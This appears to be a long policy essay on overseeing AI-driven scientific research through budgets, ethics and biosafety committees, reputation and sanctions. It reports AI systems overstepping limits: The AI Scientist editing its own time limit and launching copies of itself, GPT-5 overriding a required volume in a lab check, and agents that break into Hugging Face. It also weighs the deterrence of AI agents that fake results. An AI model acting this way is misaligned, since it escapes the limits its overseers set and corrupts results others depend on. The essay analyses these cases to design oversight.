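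Falling costs weaken the control more gradually. If the price of an experiment halves every year, a budget that buys 1,000 experiments in the first year buys 8,000 in the fourth. The money that once paid for sequencing one human genome now pays for thousands. A funder can limit the number of experiments instead of the money, but eventually some work becomes cheap enough to do without a grant. Tomašev and colleagues warn that desktop machines for making DNA could let people avoid the laboratories that screen orders. They suggest building the machines to run only with signed permission from a certified source, which would replace control over money with control over equipment.

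Control also fails if a research AI can earn its own resources. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* would allow this in some cases. Under one of its proposals, an AI system that developed a treatment for a neglected disease would receive a voucher for time on public computers, which it could use for its own later research or trade. The paper also recommends that AI systems working to improve AI should not be able to acquire computing power independently. The two proposals apply to different kinds of research, but that separation would be hard to maintain if vouchers could be traded. A successful system would need fewer approvals over time, much as a scientist with a large private income can ignore a grant panel. A funder could prevent this by issuing vouchers that expire, cannot be transferred, and can be used only for projects a person has approved.

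An AI system might also take resources that nobody has given it. Sakana AI reported a small example in 2024 from the first version of The AI Scientist. When some experiments exceeded the time limit its developers had set, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it wrote code that kept launching new copies of itself, and a person had to intervene. The system treated its budget as an obstacle, though apparently only because it was trying to finish its task. It took nothing from outsiders, unlike the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

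The developers had put the time limit where the system could change it. Sakana AI recommended running such systems in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. Similarly, a spending limit is much safer if a bank or computing provider enforces it than if the agent tracks its own spending, and safer still if the agent can't open another account elsewhere.

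## Ethics and biosafety committees

Ethics and biosafety committees judge whether research is safe and ethical enough to begin, while funders and peer reviewers mostly judge its quality.

### Where prior approval came from

In 1947 an American court at Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners, and its judgment set out ten rules for research on people. These rules, now known as the Nuremberg Code, make the subject's voluntary consent essential. They also require the scientist in charge to stop an experiment likely to injure or kill someone, which leaves enforcement to the researcher. Later versions of the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, first adopted in 1964, require a committee independent of the researcher and the sponsor to approve each study in advance.

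American medicine continued to trust researchers for some time. In 1966 the doctor Henry Beecher described a series of studies that had put patients at risk, often without telling them. Jordan (2019) writes in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* that Beecher still looked to conscientious and responsible investigators to protect the public. In 1972 journalists revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent 40 years watching syphilis progress in hundreds of Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, leaving them untreated even after penicillin became the standard cure. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which required institutions seeking federal health funding for research on people to set up review boards. In 1991 federal agencies adopted a shared set of rules for these boards, the Common Rule.

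Biosafety committees began after the Asilomar conference, not in response to a scandal. NIH issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in 1976, and local committees became responsible for applying them. Jordan counted 1,362 registered committees in September 2019.

### A drug trial and a modified bacterium

Suppose a cardiologist at an American university wants to know whether a common blood-pressure drug works better at night than in the morning. She could change one patient's schedule without asking anyone, but she would need an institutional review board's approval to run a trial, because it would be a systematic study meant to produce general knowledge about people and because federal money would pay for it.

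Her protocol explains the purpose of the trial, how she will choose volunteers, what will happen to them, and how she will obtain consent and protect their data. The board first considers how risky the study is. Some harmless studies are exempt from full review, but a drug trial normally goes to the whole board. The board has at least five members with varied backgrounds, including someone with no other tie to the university. Anyone with a conflict of interest must stay out of the decision.

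The board might tell the researcher to exclude patients who are prone to falls, or to rewrite a consent form that understates the risk of dizziness. The form must also describe other treatments and state that volunteers can leave without penalty. If the board refuses the trial, the university's leaders can't overrule it. If she goes ahead anyway, she may face a charge of research misconduct, and journals may reject or retract her paper.

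The university is also responsible for breaches, because it has promised the government in writing to follow the rules. In 2001 a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study that a Johns Hopkins University board had approved. The researchers and the board had missed old reports that the inhaled drug could damage the lungs. Regulators suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days.

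Suppose a biologist wants to test a genetically modified bacterium in mice, and the bacterium can cause a treatable illness in people. The current NIH Guidelines require him to get approval from the institutional biosafety committee before he starts, because he will put live modified microbes into whole animals at the second of four containment levels. He would usually need no approval just to buy modified mice. To make a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors rely on to control it, he would also need the NIH director's approval.

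This committee also has at least five members. Together they must understand recombinant DNA work, and at least two must come from outside the institution. They consider how easily the bacterium infects people, how it spreads, how long it survives outside a host, and whether a treatment exists. They can require particular equipment, staff training or a higher containment level. The biologist must make sure his staff comply, and the institution must report serious accidents and violations to NIH, which can withdraw funding.

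Both committees decide mainly from the applicant's own description of the work, which may be false.

### How well the committees work

In 2009 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested three commercial review boards by sending them a protocol for a made-up study of a surgical gel from a medical device company they had invented. Two boards rejected it, and one of these considered it extremely risky. The third, Coast IRB, approved it. The investigators also registered a fictitious review board with the federal health department.

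Three boards are too few to estimate how often such a fraud would succeed. But the case exposed a weakness, since a sponsor that two boards had rejected could still have used the third. Commercial boards also charge for their reviews, which gives them a reason to please their customers. Coast described itself as the victim of a fraud, and it closed later that year.

The office examined the subject again in 2023 and found that federal officials inspected relatively few boards each year and had not evaluated how well boards protect people. Independent boards, many of them businesses, handled about half of the reviews of new drug research by 2021, up from about a quarter in 2012. The health department's inspector general had warned in 1998 that boards were reviewing too much, too quickly and with too little expertise.

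After five decades, nobody has a good measure of how much harm ethics boards prevent. Researchers have tested journal reviewers by planting errors in papers, but have rarely tested the boards in a similar way. The boards may prevent a great deal of harm, because researchers who expect a review probably drop their worst ideas before applying, but harm prevented this way leaves no record.

The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui bypassed ethics review. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese authorities found that he and his colleagues had forged an ethics approval. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences.

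Neither prior approval nor professional reputation protected the children. Several American scientists had heard about his plans beforehand, and some objected to him in private, but none made the plans public. The punishment may still have deterred others.

### The ban on dangerous gain-of-function research

The newest American rules remove some experiments from the committees' discretion. The Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research (United States Government, 2026), dated 20 July and announced by NIH on 28 July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means work that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making a biological agent more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. The policy also bans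 funding for research in countries of concern, or abroad with institutions or people of concern. Officials will list these countries, institutions and people.

Jordan found nearly the same seven outcomes in an earlier policy on dual-use research, where they led to extra review instead of a ban. That policy focused on listed pathogens and toxins, while the new one covers any biological agent. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money now have to assess all their life sciences research, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

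A project that only might lead to one of the outcomes can still get federal money, but it has to pass several new reviews. Before applying, the principal investigator must state in writing whether the work meets either definition. If it might, the investigator analyses the risks and benefits with a new institutional committee with at least five experts. Another official certifies that the application is truthful. If the agency wants to fund the project, the investigator and the committee write a full assessment and a plan to prevent the dangerous outcome, and send both to a single national review body. That body should normally make a recommendation within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which investigators reported no such risk.

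A researcher or institution that violates the rules can lose current federal funding and up to five years of eligibility for federal life sciences money, and the government may treat one researcher's violation as the institution's. A false certification could also lead to a claim under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who obtain federal money by lying. An investigator can lose funding even for failing to recognise and report dangerous work that arises unexpectedly.

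The policy exempts purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. A scientist may therefore use software to design a new form of a biological agent, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make it. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor how AI and biology are combining. For research AI, the exemption puts the check at the point where a design moves from software to the laboratory. In ordinary science someone usually has to write a proposal at that point, but in an automated laboratory designs can pass from software to robots every day under a proposal that a funder approved months earlier.

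Like the funding pause of 2014 to 2017, the ban covers only federal money. But institutions that accept federal money must also look for risky work funded by other sponsors and report it once a year. Institutions that take no federal money are "strongly encouraged" to set up similar reviews, and warned that not doing so may count against them if they later apply for federal funds.

The policy gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October, to establish the national review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance. Another passage of the policy allows 180 days for guidance, which would be January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps all projects the agency has flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until both the review body and the guidance are in place. Neither appears to have been announced by early October.

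### A wider job for biosafety committees

NIH is also rewriting the rules for ordinary biosafety committees. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) introduced a draft on 19 August and invited comments until 19 October. The new rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so the 1976 guidelines, as amended, still apply. The table shows the main changes NIH (2026) proposes.

| Subject | Current rules | Draft rules |
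|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA | Biohazards more broadly, including natural pathogens and toxins |
| Institution's promise | Register the committee and update NIH every year | Give a written assurance, which NIH must approve every four years |
| Low-risk projects | Members cannot approve work on the committee's behalf | One member or a few may approve certain kinds of work |
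| Accidents | Report significant ones to NIH | Report serious ones to NIH and post all reports online |
| Modified plants | Covered | Mostly not covered |

The draft would cover work with dangerous natural viruses even if scientists never alter the viruses' genes. Such work can fall outside the current guidelines, though other rules may apply. The draft would also cover privately funded work at any institution that receives NIH money.

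None of these changes is specific to AI, but two would affect automated laboratories. Low-risk work could start sooner if it needed only one committee member's approval. Public accident reports would help committees learn how robots and AI planners fail, provided someone recorded the AI system's part in each accident.

### What people still did in two automated laboratories

The largest published test of a general-purpose AI model in an automated biology laboratory ended in early 2026. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5's task was to reduce the cost of making proteins in a mixture that contains the working parts of cells but no living cells. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reported a 40% reduction after tests of more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates.

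Smith, Wong and colleagues' *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes a system in which GPT-5 designed batches of mixtures, software checked that the laboratory could run them, and robots combined the ingredients and measured how much protein each mixture produced. GPT-5 then analysed the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next batch. Six rounds over six months tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates; the whole project used more of both. The cost of a gram of the test protein, a harmless fluorescent marker, fell to $422, from $698 in the best earlier work, which came from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. Jewett called the new result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

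People did more than the word "autonomous" might suggest. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' instructions, prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and changed some solutions after GPT-5 reported that repeat measurements varied too much. They also improved the cell extract and the DNA partway through. People decided which of GPT-5's suggested new ingredients to buy. Before the fourth round, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the record it was meant to beat. Results improved sharply after that, so the experiment doesn't show what GPT-5 could have done alone.

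The software that checked designs had a list of permitted ingredients, volumes and plate layouts. Only two of the 480 plates were badly flawed. On one, GPT-5 had tried to override the required amount of a basic solution to make room for other ingredients, and the mixtures exceeded the permitted volume. Staff then tightened the software's checks. On the other, an error in converting units left only two sugars in the wells. Both flaws were harmless here, but the first shows that an AI planner can get past a limit its developers thought they had set. The software also checked only whether experiments made sense and would run, not whether they were safe.

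AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, automated more of the work. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its six AI agents. Four plan experiments, propose improvements, search the literature and keep track of chemicals. The other two write the code that controls the instruments and run the experiments. At Ginkgo, people had written the robots' instructions, but AutoDNA's agents wrote them from the instruments' manuals. In its most complex task, storing data in DNA, the system coordinated more than 20 instruments through over 9,300 steps.

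In one test, a user asked AutoDNA to make short strands of DNA with the highest yield, then in the least time. Its agents compared two washing solutions, chose one, and changed several concentrations. Over five rounds, the yield of each step rose from 93% to about 98%. The agents stopped when a shorter reaction time began to reduce the yield. In another test, AutoDNA checked eight DNA samples and agreed with a manual test about which were positive.

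Wu and colleagues say that the agents needed no human intervention during these experiments, but people had built the platform, connected its instruments and chosen the goals, and somebody presumably had to keep it stocked. The developers ran all the tests themselves, on tasks with easily measured results, but the laboratory is meant for non-specialists who describe what they want in ordinary language. A biosafety committee normally expects the applicant to understand the experiment, and these users might not understand it.

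### When the protocol keeps changing

A protocol describes work that researchers plan to do. The Declaration of Helsinki forbids changes to an approved study of human subjects unless the committee agrees to them, and researchers can usually comply because they change their plans only occasionally. GPT-5 changed its plans after every round, and each round contained between 1,656 and 7,809 mixtures. No committee could have reviewed every new mixture as a change to the protocol, but treating none of them as changes would have meant approving in advance whatever GPT-5 proposed.

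A committee could instead approve a range of experiments. It would list the organisms, materials, quantities and containment level that the AI system may use, and a person would have to review any design outside those limits before it could go ahead. Ethics boards already do something similar with adaptive clinical trials, in which researchers decide in advance how results will change the doses or end a treatment. The GPT-5 project had a partial version of this, a list of permitted ingredients. A person had to obtain anything new that GPT-5 requested, and a committee could have reviewed the request at that point.

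The project moved slowly enough that a committee could have reviewed each round. GPT-5 could design thousands of mixtures quickly, but the robots needed time to run them and the reactions took most of a day. Six rounds in six months would have meant one meeting a month. The last three rounds took only two months, and future laboratories will probably be faster still, but there is a limit to how fast experiments with living things can go.

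A committee that approves a range of experiments should also consider how small risks add up across them. Under the 2026 policy, research generally counts as potentially dangerous only if experts would expect more than a trivial likelihood of a dangerous outcome. If each experiment independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing something dangerous, an expert might reasonably call that highly unlikely for a single experiment. Over 36,000 experiments, the chance of at least one such result would be about 97% (1 − 0.9999^36,000). A committee that judged experiments one at a time could therefore approve a dangerous series without misjudging any single experiment. The mixtures in the GPT-5 project carried no comparable risk.

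A change to an approved protocol can affect safety even if it has nothing to do with the biology. When AutoDNA's heater is busy, its agents can rewrite their code to use a different instrument that reaches the same temperature. This saves time and makes no difference for most work. But a biosafety committee may have approved the original instrument because it was inside a sealed cabinet. The agents would need to know which features of the plan were there for safety, and protocols written for human readers often omit this.

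Research on people can change even faster, because much of it now takes place online. In 2025 the moderators of a debating forum on Reddit revealed that researchers connected with the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments there to test whether the comments changed people's minds. A university ethics committee had reviewed the project, but according to the moderators, the researchers later switched to arguments tailored to each user's personal details without consulting the committee again. A research AI looking for the most persuasive approach might make the same change overnight, treating it as an ordinary improvement to the experiment.

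### Who would be the principal investigator

In the first three rounds of the GPT-5 project, a language model instructed to act as a "principal investigator" criticised and scored the designs. Smith and colleagues could not establish that its scores picked out better designs. The best mixtures came from high-scoring and low-scoring designs alike, and costs kept falling in the two rounds without scoring. Even if its criticism was useful, the model could not answer for the work, which is the part of a principal investigator's job that matters to a committee.

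American rules assume that a person monitors research for danger. Under the 2026 policy, the principal investigator must assess the research continuously, halt it immediately if it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. With research AI, the investigator would still have this legal duty, but it would be much harder to perform. In the last three rounds of the GPT-5 project, the laboratory tested about 250 new mixtures a day on average. An investigator who looked at the results once a month could miss a problem for weeks, even if they reported it within 24 hours of noticing it.

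It is also unclear who should have the duty in a laboratory that serves outside customers. The customer knows what the experiment is for but may not understand how it works. The laboratory's operator knows the machines and materials but may not know the purpose. The AI developer knows how the model behaves in general but may know nothing about the particular experiment. Each could truthfully say that someone else was better able to notice the danger. For physical hazards, the operator seems the best choice, because its staff can stop the robots. The customer would still be responsible for misstating the experiment's purpose.

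### Proposed replacements

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that discussion of AI and biology has concentrated on deliberate attacks and should pay more attention to accidents. AI is likely to increase the number of experiments and of people attempting them, including hobbyists and new companies with harmless intentions but little safety training. GovAI wants developers to require a biosafety certificate before giving anyone access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities. It also proposes a central register of accidents and near misses, and wants insurers, funders and investors to consider safety standards.

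For automated laboratories, GovAI recommends standards for physical containment and for stop conditions, which are circumstances in which an experiment must halt until someone reviews it. A laboratory might stop, for example, if a filter failed, if something grew where nothing should, or if a design included an organism the committee had not approved. Stop conditions work at machine speed, like the circuit breakers in financial markets, but they are less useful against dangers that nobody anticipated or that no sensor can detect.

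Companies that make DNA to order already screen many orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and by checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Research AI would have to pass the same checks if it bought DNA from such a company. But software that looks for resemblance to known threats can miss new designs. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening programs failed to recognise them, although updates to the programs fixed most of these failures.

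A laboratory that makes its own DNA could avoid this screening, but AutoDNA is still far from making whole genes. The strand in its published analysis was eight letters long. At AutoDNA's average yield of 97.7% per step, only about one strand in ten would be complete after 100 steps.

Jordan proposes a new committee modelled mainly on biosafety committees. It would have at least seven human members, including AI experts and someone from outside the institution, and would sort projects into four risk groups. A classroom demonstration on an isolated computer would be exempt. Systems that could copy or correct themselves on an open network, and tests of emergency shutdown mechanisms in advanced systems, would also need advice from a national committee. Each institution would name an official responsible for the committee's work, and a public register would list the projects.

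The 2019 design is meant for research on AI. If AI were doing the research, the committee could decide how much freedom a system should have before a laboratory connected it to equipment. It would then need a biosafety committee to judge what the system could do with that equipment, since a system that was harmless with sugar solutions might be dangerous with viruses. Jordan expects the new committee to work with existing ones, but she warns that review boards can become slow and bureaucratic, or fall under the influence of powerful interests. She also leaves open who should go to prison if an approved system causes harm.

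Committees might use AI to check applications for missing information, compare each new design with the approved range, and search old papers for warnings like the ones that Johns Hopkins missed. Published tests of language models as assistants to ethics committees are few and small, and mostly use sample cases instead of live applications. A better test would build on the Government Accountability Office's 2009 investigation. The investigators could send their fictitious study to only three boards, but an examiner could give an AI assistant thousands of false or dangerous protocols mixed with sound ones and count how many of the bad ones it caught. The examiner would also need to check whether committee members still read the protocols carefully once they had the assistant's assessment.

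### Physical access and human responsibility

Some of a committee's power comes from control over laboratories and dangerous materials. An AI studying living pathogens needs these as much as a biologist does. An automated laboratory strengthens this control in one way, because every experiment passes through software that can block and record it, a check that committees don't have on experiments scientists do by hand.

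Committees have much less control through restricting access when the work needs no laboratory. Computer-only design is exempt from the 2026 policy, and an AI system can run a study on people through an ordinary internet account. Hospitals still control access to their patients, but no one controls access to all the people who might reply to a message. Online platforms could detect and block some of these studies, but they have no duty to act as ethics committees and know little about what a committee has approved.

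Part of a committee's power depends on holding someone responsible for describing the plans truthfully, reporting accidents and stopping work that becomes dangerous. An operator can take on these duties for a research AI, but will do them well only if the penalties are serious and the operator can see what the system is doing. He Jiankui had reason to fear punishment and still forged his ethics approval, so holding someone responsible was unreliable even when that person was the researcher.

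Committees could therefore require a containment laboratory to accept designs from a research AI only while a named, qualified person was on duty and responsible for the work. That person would have the authority to stop the robots and a limited number of experiments to watch, and the system would pause when they went home. These pauses would sacrifice some of the speed that makes automated laboratories attractive, which would probably not be worthwhile for low-risk work like the GPT-5 project. The delay would be easier to justify for work with dangerous pathogens, which a single mistake could spread beyond the building.

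## Reputation and tenure

Applicants tell ethics and biosafety committees the truth partly because a scientist caught lying, to a committee or in a paper, can lose a reputation that took decades to build.

### How scientists earn and lose trust

A scientist earns credit by being first to a discovery. Trust comes more slowly, as other people build on the work and find that it holds up. Nobody can repeat every experiment they rely on, so colleagues, editors and grant panels judge a new result partly by who reported it. A trusted scientist therefore finds it easier to publish, raise money and recruit good students, all of which help with the next discovery.

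Trust can disappear much faster. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2015) describes the case of Charles Glueck, a leading researcher on cholesterol and heart disease with 200 publications. In 1987 NIH censured him for serious misconduct in one of them. He had to resign from the University of Cincinnati's medical school and never received NIH money again. But a hospital in the same city hired him to direct its cholesterol centre, and he was still doing research in 2014.

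Much of the punishment for misconduct comes from colleagues who stop relying on the offender's work. No committee orders this and few people announce it, but citations roughly measure it.

### What a retraction costs

When a journal retracts a paper, it tells readers to disregard that paper. Azoulay and colleagues identified 376 faculty members at American medical schools who had retracted papers, and compared them with 759 who had published in the same journal issues. The researchers counted citations only to papers published before the retraction, and excluded any on the same narrow subject as the retracted paper. The papers they counted hadn't changed, so a fall in citations would probably reflect a loss of trust in the author.

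After a retraction, citations to the scientists' older papers fell by 10.7% relative to the comparison group, and the gap seemed to widen over time. The fall was 17.6% when the cause was misconduct, such as fabricated data, and 8.2% when it was an honest mistake, such as a contaminated sample. Eminent scientists, meaning the top quarter by earlier citations or funding, suffered the largest falls, but only when the cause was misconduct. Eminent scientists guilty of misconduct clearly lost more than those who had made mistakes, but the evidence that they lost more than less eminent scientists guilty of misconduct is weaker.

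Azoulay and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how colleagues update their opinions. Suppose they think a scientist has a probability *r* of being reliable, and that unreliable scientists have α times as many retractions as reliable ones. After a retraction, they should lower the probability to

r′ = r / (r + α(1 − r))

A scientist who started at 80% would drop to 50% if α were 4, and to about 14% if α were 25. If colleagues treat misconduct as much stronger evidence than a mistake, eminent scientists will lose more reputation for it because they have more to lose. However, misconduct caused about the same share of retractions among eminent scientists as among others. That doesn't fit the model, because it implies that misconduct shouldn't have been stronger evidence of unreliability than a mistake. Colleagues may have overreacted because scandals about famous people get more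 publicity, or they may have punished the offenders to deter others.

Jin, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, studied how the harm from a retraction is divided among co-authors. They examined 276 retracted papers with 732 authors whose earlier work they could match closely to similar papers. They left out authors with more than one retraction, and errors that the authors had reported themselves. Citations to the authors' earlier work fell by 4.8% in the first two years and by 13.0% after five or more. Eminent co-authors lost little or nothing, and less established authors bore almost all of the loss, especially those who had worked with someone eminent.

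The two studies can both be right. Azoulay and colleagues mostly compared senior scientists on different papers, and their sample included people with many retractions. Jin and colleagues compared co-authors of the same paper and excluded serial fraud, where a famous scientist's guilt is clearest. When blame is uncertain, colleagues seem to assume that the junior author was at fault. It usually is uncertain, since Azoulay and colleagues could find someone clearly singled out for blame in only 24 of their 376 cases. Misconduct therefore damages reputations, but not reliably that of the person responsible.

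### When misconduct pays

Whether these losses are large enough to deter anyone depends on how likely they are. The usual condition, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968, is that misconduct does not pay when the gain from it is smaller than the chance of detection multiplied by the loss. In symbols,

g < d × L

where *g* is the gain, *d* the chance of detection and *L* the loss if someone detects the misconduct. Suppose a faked result is worth 1, the chance of detection is 10% and the loss is 20. The expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2, which is more than the gain, so cheating doesn't pay. It would break even if the chance of detection fell to 5%, or if the loss fell to 10, as it might for a scientist close to retirement.

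The actual chance of detection is probably low. Journals retract roughly one article in 10,000, according to Azoulay and colleagues, while surveys suggest that misconduct is far more common. For *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (2022), Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues surveyed researchers at Dutch universities and medical centres, and 6,813 completed the questionnaire. For the most sensitive questions, they used a method in which chance partly determines each answer, so a "yes" proves nothing about the person who gave it. They estimated that 8.3% had fabricated or falsified research at least once in three years.

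Among respondents, a one-standard-deviation increase in belief in scientific norms went with 21% lower odds of reporting fabrication or falsification, though this result was only just statistically significant. The same increase in the expectation that reviewers would notice such misconduct went with about 38% lower odds. Expecting collaborators to notice had no clear association.

The pattern was different for questionable research practices, such as leaving out a study's flaws or citing selectively. Just over half of respondents often did at least one of these things. Belief in norms was associated with 12% lower odds of doing so, and pressure to publish with 22% higher odds. Fear of reviewers made no difference, even though the questions about detection concerned these same practices. Deterrence may therefore work mainly against outright fraud, while norms may also restrain less serious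 but much more common faults.

These are associations, and the cause could run the other way, since someone who has cheated successfully may conclude that reviewers notice little. At the institutions where Gopalakrishna and colleagues could calculate a response rate, it was only about 21%. The level of misconduct is uncertain too. *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers* (Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 0.2% to 0.3% of 7,291 respondents admitted to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The Dutch survey's extra protection for respondents may explain part of the gap between the two surveys.

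Colleagues may see more misconduct than they report. *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices* cites analyses in which 2% to 3% of researchers admitted to misconduct, but 14% to 30% had observed it in others. Several people can witness the same offence, so the figures are not directly comparable. Misconduct that a colleague notices is no more likely to be punished unless someone reports it.

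### The two effects of tenure

Speaking up is safer for someone who can't easily lose their job. American universities usually give new faculty members several years to prove themselves, then either grant tenure or let them go. A tenured professor can criticize a popular theory, a funder or the university itself. Tenure also protects professors who work little, treat their students badly or are wrong, because it makes every tenured professor hard to dismiss.

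Tenure can protect scientists whose views contribute to serious harm. Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, denied from 1987 that HIV causes AIDS. He lost grants and most of his scientific standing but kept his post. In 2000 South Africa's president put him on an advisory panel, and researchers later estimated that the government's delay in providing AIDS drugs led to more than 300,000 deaths. But the power to dismiss Duesberg for his opinions would also have let the university dismiss dissenters who turned out to be right.

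*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 American faculty members from five years before tenure to five years after. The average number of papers they published rose steeply until the year before tenure, then stayed near that peak in laboratory sciences such as biology and chemistry but declined in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. Very few stopped publishing altogether.

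Their research also changed. About two-thirds took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and their papers more often combined earlier research in unusual ways. But a smaller share of these papers were among the top 5% most cited in their subfield and year. These changes are roughly what one would expect if job security encouraged people to take risks. Tripodi and colleagues found no similar break in publication rates among comparable researchers outside the tenure system, but they caution that they cannot prove tenure caused the changes.

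The difference between fields suggests that tenure removes one sanction and leaves others. Professors in laboratory sciences still have to impress other people because they need grants and staff, while mathematicians need much less of both. It is less clear whether tenure affects misconduct. In the Dutch survey, an estimated 8.9% of associate and full professors had fabricated or falsified research, compared with 7.3% of postdocs and assistant professors, but the uncertainty is too large to establish a difference. Senior posts in the Netherlands also differ slightly from American tenure.

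An equivalent of tenure for research AI would be guaranteed computing time regardless of its results. The case for this is weaker than for people, because an AI system with no fear of dismissal doesn't need job security to disagree. But if operators replaced every model that produced unwelcome findings, the remaining models would tend to be agreeable. Operators could avoid this by keeping unwelcome findings on record and having others test them, without giving up the power to switch the model off. The people who supervise research AI may need protection more than the AI does, because they have jobs to lose.

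### An agent with nothing to lose

Under the deterrence condition, better records alone can't deter research AI. Complete logs might raise the chance of detection from 10% to 90%, but if the AI system loses nothing when it is caught, the expected loss is still 0.9 × 0 = 0, and any gain exceeds it. Detection is still useful for quality control, because people can correct a false result before anyone relies on it.

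The calculation changes if the operator bears the loss. With a gain of 1, a 10% chance of detection and a penalty of 20, an operator would lose 1 on average from each faked result, so it has a reason to supervise. How much it should spend on supervision depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose the AI system fakes one result in 50 without being told to. The operator should then pay at most 0.02 per result for a perfect check. If the penalty were 100, each fake would cost the operator 9 on average, and the check would be worth up to 0.18 per result. An operator facing a small penalty might therefore pay for only a superficial check.

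Operators could also respond to a large penalty by keeping worse records. Whoever sets the penalty would need to make logging compulsory and treat missing logs as an offence. They could also reward operators for confessing. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of MAN, which avoided a fine of around 1.2 billion euros by revealing its cartel with other European truck makers to regulators. Science already rewards confession informally. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research in which the citation penalty disappeared when authors reported their own errors.

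### Copies, identities and stakes

A sanction can be stronger when an AI system has many copies. If one copy fakes data, every other copy becomes suspect because they all have the same training, whereas colleagues learn little about one biologist from another's fraud. An institution could reasonably suspend all the copies.

Suppose an operator runs 100 copies of a research AI and each copy fakes one result. Each fake brings a gain of 1, with a 1% chance of detection and a loss of 20 if detected. If the institution punishes each copy separately, the expected loss per fake is 0.2, which is less than the gain. If it withdraws all 100 copies after detecting a single fake, the loss is 20 for each copy, or 2,000 in total. The chance of detecting at least one fake is about 63%, assuming detections are independent, so the expected loss is about 1,270, against a total gain of 100.

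Such a severe sanction may be hard to use. Thousands of laboratories could depend on the same model, and most would have done nothing wrong. The institution would face pressure to blame the prompt, the surrounding software or one careless user, and sometimes that would be correct. Idowu and colleagues regard attribution as the main difficulty with sanctions on AI agents, because behaviour is very hard to trace to particular parts of a model or episodes in its training.

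Operators can also abandon an identity that has a bad reputation. Idowu and colleagues imagine a developer that responds to a sanction on "Model A" by releasing "Model A.1", with a 1% change in its parameters. A system of persistent identities would need a rule for how much a model can change before it counts as new. Giving every new identity little access at first would partly address the problem, because operators would gain less by discarding a damaged reputation, but honest newcomers would also have to wait. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* calls for agents to have "cryptographically verifiable reputation", which could prevent someone from forging a record but not from starting a new one.

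The same market design also uses stakes, which are deposits made in advance and forfeited if misconduct is detected. If a fake is worth 1 and has a 10% chance of being detected, the stake has to exceed 10 to deter it. If logging raises that chance to 50%, a stake of just over 2 is enough. Better logs could therefore make stakes affordable for small universities. But a stake can't deter misconduct whose gain is much larger than the deposit, and forfeiting it wouldn't undo a serious accident.

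Someone also has to decide when an agent should lose its stake or reputation, and rivals may have reason to make false accusations. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) proposes a court for a simulated market of AI agents. An agent pays 1 unit to file a complaint. A guilty defendant pays 5 units and the victim receives 3, while an agent that files a false complaint pays a further 2. The court decides from a public ledger, so it would work only for misconduct that leaves a trace there.

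Reputation can be useful even if it deters nobody, because others can use it to decide whom to ignore. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI agents maintained a shared body of knowledge and lost influence when they misbehaved. Over 500 rounds, no agent committed enough violations to trigger a formal sanction, partly because the reputation system had already reduced the influence of the worst agents. The simulation therefore couldn't show whether the sanctions would deter anyone. Such filtering works on an agent that doesn't care about its reputation, but it is slow to catch one that behaves well until others trust it and then exploits their trust.

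### Do AI agents respond to punishment?

Developers can change an AI system's behaviour by building penalties into its training. Idowu and colleagues describe simulated pricing agents that learned to collude, but colluded less as the experimenters raised the penalty for high prices. The penalty worked because it changed what the agents learned. If an institution threatens to fine a model that has already been trained, it only gives the model more text to read, and the model's response is much harder to predict.

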